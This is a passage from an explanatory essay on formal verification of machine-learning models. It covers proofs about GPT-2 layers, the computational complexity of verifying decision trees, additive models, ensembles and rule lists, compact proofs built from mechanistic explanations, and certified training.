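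Zhang and colleagues also analysed GPT-2 from end to end, which they believe nobody had done for a model of this size. However, they estimated part of the error from samples and doubled the estimate for safety. They looked for counterexamples to 450 of their results on GPT-2 and a smaller model and found none, which is good evidence but not a proof.

Work on larger models is more limited. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) analysed single layers of GPT-2 and of four open models with one to two billion parameters. They bounded how far a readable substitute for part of a model can differ from the original. For each layer, they built the set of inputs from the values that paraphrased sentences produce there. The results for different layers don't combine into a proof about the whole model, and Ladner and Althoff say verifiers don't yet scale that far.

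*BlockCert* (2025) issues certificates for parts of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. The certificates rely on errors measured on test prompts, and the paper claims no guarantee for all inputs. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) takes the part of GPT-2 that performs one task and replaces some of its attention with small programs. A solver can then check exact claims, but only about this modified model and only for a finite list of inputs.

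Even a better verifier could not prove a property that the network violates. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's prediction of the next word in 21% of cases. For those sentences, no sound verifier could prove that synonyms never change the prediction.

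## Are interpretable models easier to verify?

In 2013, Muehlhauser summarised the common view that people can check a transparent system in more ways than a black box. This holds for proofs about some readable models, but not all. Verifying a model takes little computation if a program can examine its parts one at a time, but even a few parts can prevent this, however easy they are to read.

### Finding the highest output

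A useful test case is the property that a model's output never exceeds some limit for inputs in a given box. A program that can find the model's highest output over that box can always decide whether the property holds.

For a single decision tree, a program can find the highest output over a given box of inputs in one pass over the leaves. Each leaf covers a box of inputs and gives them all the same output, so the program skips the leaves that lie outside the given box and takes the highest output among the rest. The time the proof takes therefore grows with the number of leaves, which is also a common proxy for how hard a tree is to read.

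Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, study the more general question of how far a model's output can differ from that of a trusted reference model, such as an established credit score. If both models are trees, the program compares every pair of overlapping leaves, which takes at most 20,480 comparisons for a tree with 1,024 leaves and a reference tree with 20. A reference model also makes it easier to state what to prove. However, Wei and colleagues warn that a large difference is only a reason to investigate, because the new model may have found a real pattern.

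Additive models are just as easy if each curve is a table of values. Suppose a model of pneumonia risk starts from a score of −2.2 and adds one number for each of three features:

| Feature | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | under 50: −0.8 | 50 to 70: +0.1 | over 70: +0.6 |
| Systolic blood pressure | under 90: +0.9 | 90 to 160: −0.1 | over 160: +0.2 |
| Temperature (°C) | under 36: +0.5 | 36 to 39: −0.1 | over 39: +0.2 |

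A hospital wants to prove that the predicted risk never exceeds 25% for patients aged 70 or younger whose blood pressure is at least 90. For these patients, the highest values are 0.1 for age, 0.2 for blood pressure and 0.5 for temperature. The highest score is therefore −2.2 + 0.8 = −1.4, which is a risk of 20%, so the property holds. If the limit were 15%, the same three values would give a counterexample, a 60-year-old with high blood pressure and a low temperature.

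The proof uses seven table entries instead of their twelve combinations. With 46 features of ten values each, it would use 460 entries instead of 10⁴⁶ combinations. Interval bounds are exact here because each input occurs only once, so there is no dependency effect.

The highest point of each curve must also be easy to find. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that this is easy for tables and splines (smooth curves made of simple polynomials), but not for curves computed by neural networks. Even a network with one input can produce a curve with many straight pieces. Chaining ten copies of the tent 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½) takes only 20 ReLUs and gives 1,024 pieces.

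They report the same difficulty for curves made of boosted trees, but I don't think this matters for explainable boosting machines. Trees that use a single feature can change their output only at their thresholds, so a program can list the thresholds and check each interval between them.

### Pairs of features

If a model includes terms for pairs of features, the calculation is no longer guaranteed to be easy. For example, a model might have three yes-or-no features and a table for each pair, which adds 1 if the two features differ and 0 if they are the same. The model's highest output is 2, although the tables' highest values add up to 3, because three yes-or-no values can't all differ from one another.

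With more features, tables like these can represent any graph. Each feature is a point, and each table is a link between two points. The highest output is the largest number of links that can run between two groups when the points are split into those groups. Computer scientists call the problem of finding this number max-cut and have known since the 1970s that it is NP-hard, so no method can quickly find the highest output of every additive model with pairs unless P = NP.

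The pneumonia model had only ten pairs of features, so it would be easy to check. Ten pairs are enough to link every feature to every other in a group of at most five, which gives 100,000 combinations if each feature has ten values. The readmission model had 500 pairs, and whether a program could check it quickly would depend on how the pairs overlap.

In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of features that guarantees a prediction even if the other features change slightly. For additive models made of neural networks, the number of verifier runs needed grows only in proportion to the size of the model. But if terms can combine even a small fixed number of features, the problem can be as hard as for an unrestricted network.

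Verifying a model with interactions between pairs of features becomes manageable if the features fall into small groups that don't interact, because a program can then treat each group as a single part. Refaeli and colleagues trained models with this restriction on nine datasets and compared them with models that used every pair of features. The restriction lowered test accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points, and on three datasets the restricted model was more accurate. For a German credit dataset, their method explained a prediction with 31% of the features on average and took less than four minutes. A standard method that removes features one at a time needed 66% of them and took 51 minutes.

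### Tree ensembles and rule lists

A sum of trees is much harder to check than one tree. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, prove this with 3-SAT, the logic puzzle that also shows why ReLU networks are hard to verify. Consider the formula

(a or b or c) and (not a or b or not c) and (not b or c or d)

Each clause gets its own tree, which checks the clause's three variables. In a formula with three clauses, each tree outputs −3 if its clause is false and 1 otherwise. If all three clauses are true, the outputs add up to 3. If any clause is false, the sum is at most 1 + 1 − 3 = −1. The ensemble's highest output is therefore positive exactly when the formula has a solution. A formula with m clauses needs m trees and uses −m in place of −3.

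Each of these trees has only four leaves, so anyone can read it. The difficulty is finding a single input that suits all of them. As with neural networks, verification can still succeed on real models despite being hard in the worst case. Kantchelian and colleagues computed the smallest change that would fool ensembles trained to recognise handwritten digits, and found these ensembles easier to fool than any other kind of model they tested. *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (2019) describes a tool that could verify models with hundreds of trees.

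The same puzzle also fits into a rule list:

- if a, b and c are all false, predict "no"
- if a and c are true and b is false, predict "no"
- if b is true and c and d are false, predict "no"
- otherwise, predict "yes"

This model predicts "yes" for some input exactly when the formula has a solution. With three rules, a person can find such an input in a minute. With thousands of rules over hundreds of features, each rule would still be readable, but proving that the list never predicts "yes" could take impractically long. This supports Muehlhauser's doubt that a logical system stays transparent as it grows from 200 rules to 100,000.

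### Which questions are hard for which models

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares models with yes-or-no features on several questions about a single prediction, such as the rejection of a loan application. In the table, "fast" means that some method always answers the question in polynomial time.

| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | ReLU networks |
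|---|---|---|---|
| How few features must change to change the answer? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Do these features guarantee the answer, whatever the others are? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of features that guarantees it? | NP-complete | Fast | Probably harder than NP |
| How many inputs that share these features get a "yes"? | Fast | As hard as counting a formula's solutions | As hard as counting a formula's solutions |

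The question in the second row is an ordinary verification problem, and it is easy to answer for both readable models. Neural networks are at least as hard to analyse as the other two models in every row. Trees are harder than linear models in the third row but easier in the fourth, so neither is easier overall. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that complexity is the right definition of interpretability, which most researchers define by what people can understand.

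*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) found that small ensembles can differ even more. A few trees are manageable, since three trees with 20 leaves each have only 8,000 combinations of leaves. But even two linear models can be hard to analyse together. Suppose one outputs "yes" if a weighted sum of yes-or-no features is at least 1,000, and the other if the same sum is at most 1,000. To find an input for which both output "yes", a program has to choose features whose weights add up to exactly 1,000, which is a well-known NP-complete problem.

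### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Understanding how a network works might make proofs about it shorter. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 151 very small transformers, each with one attention head and trained from a different random starting point. The models received four numbers from 0 to 63 and had to output the largest. They were right 99.92% of the time on average.

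By studying the weights, the researchers worked out the method the models had learned. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next lower whole number, so the largest number usually gets most of the attention. The head then copies whatever it attends to.

They used this explanation to design 102 ways to prove a lower limit on a model's accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs. The simplest runs the model on every input. A much shorter proof uses the fact that if such a model is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on related sequences with four. Still shorter proofs use the whole explanation and assume the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. The table shows averages over the 151 models.

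| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy (%) | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9 | 1 billion |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3 | 16,000 |
| Use the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2 | 8,000 |
| The same, without a correction for shared numbers | 2 million | 34.9 | 8,000 |

The "unexplained dimensions" of a proof are the quantities that must be read from the model because the explanation doesn't supply them. Shorter proofs tended to have fewer of these, so they relied on more understanding, but they also guaranteed a lower accuracy. Among proofs of similar length, the guaranteed accuracy was higher for models that matched the explanation more closely. A proof can therefore test an explanation, since an explanation that leaves out something important gives a weak guarantee.

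The last two rows show the dependency effect, because the short proofs compute separate bounds for parts of the calculation that share a number. The correction moves most of that number's effect into one part, and this change alone doubled the proved accuracy.

Small errors were a bigger obstacle. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, and the researchers could approximate each matrix well. The errors mostly cancel in the product, but the researchers had no explanation for why. Without one, a proof had to assume that the errors add up in the worst way. This made the error bound orders of magnitude larger than the real error and the proved accuracy useless.

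These proofs cover every possible input, unlike most proofs about image networks. However, nobody needed a shorter proof for this task, because a computer could run every input. The method would be valuable for models with too many inputs to try, but those are much harder to explain.

Later work has extended it to other small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) reports useful accuracy bounds for most of the networks it studied, which had learned operations from abstract algebra. All these proofs required people to write a new argument for each task.

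*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a way to automate that step. A crosscoder is a second network that describes a model's activity at many layers as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The proof treats each feature separately and adds an error term for their interactions. It then uses Lipschitz constants to bound how much the error can grow from layer to layer. If each constant were 2, an error in the first layer could grow about a thousandfold over ten layers.

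For a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories, the method gave a meaningful bound for single layers but not for the whole model. Interactions between features were a large part of the problem, as they are for additive models. The researchers therefore trained crosscoders in which a single feature accounts for most of the input to each neuron. They raised this feature's share from 30% to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy in describing the model's activity, but raising it to 80% increased the error by about 20%.

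### Training a network to be provable

Engineers can also make a network easier to verify without making it readable. In certified training, a program computes bounds on the network's scores for all small changes to each training picture. It then adjusts the weights to make the correct class score highest even in the worst case the bounds allow.

This lowers accuracy partly because the network can't use real but faint clues. Suppose cats and dogs differ by a pattern that changes each brightness value by 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. An ordinary network can add up this clue over thousands of values and become quite confident. But if every value may change by 2/255, or about 0.008, someone could add or remove the whole pattern, so a robust network can't rely on it. Loose bounds lower accuracy further because training also penalises networks that are robust but hard to prove robust.

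Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 verification competition included a set of problems on certified training. The usual measure of success is certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved local robustness. The figures below are for changes of up to 2/255 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories.

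| Network | Standard accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Certified training | 83.54 | 66.04 |
| Certified training, wider network | 85.37 | 60.28 |

Ordinary networks had already passed 93% accuracy on these photographs by 2015, so the networks in the table make more than twice as many mistakes, but they offer guarantees that ordinary networks can't. Kantchelian and colleagues note that tiny changes can fool ordinary deep networks on virtually any picture, so the certified accuracy of those networks would be close to zero.

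The wider network has higher standard accuracy but lower certified accuracy, though 14.33% of its checks timed out. If that is a share of all test images, the network is both correct and robust on between 60.28% and 74.61% of them. A faster verifier might therefore show that it is the more robust of the two.

In one experiment, training for provability also produced a sparser description of a model. Ladner and Althoff studied sparse autoencoders, which re-express a language model's internal activity as features with readable labels. In one of their examples, replacing a word with a synonym changed the main features from ones about growing a pathogen to ones about workplace culture. Someone using the labels to screen for dangerous requests would have let this one through.

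Ladner and Althoff retrained an autoencoder for one layer of GPT-2 with a method similar to certified training. The proved limit on its error fell by about 90%, and the average number of active features fell by 81% to about 14, which gives a person fewer labels to read. But the verifier could prove for only two or three of a sentence's 20 strongest features that they stay among the strongest when synonyms replace words in the sentence. Ladner and Althoff think the cause is probably GPT-2 itself, because its predictions often change with the wording.
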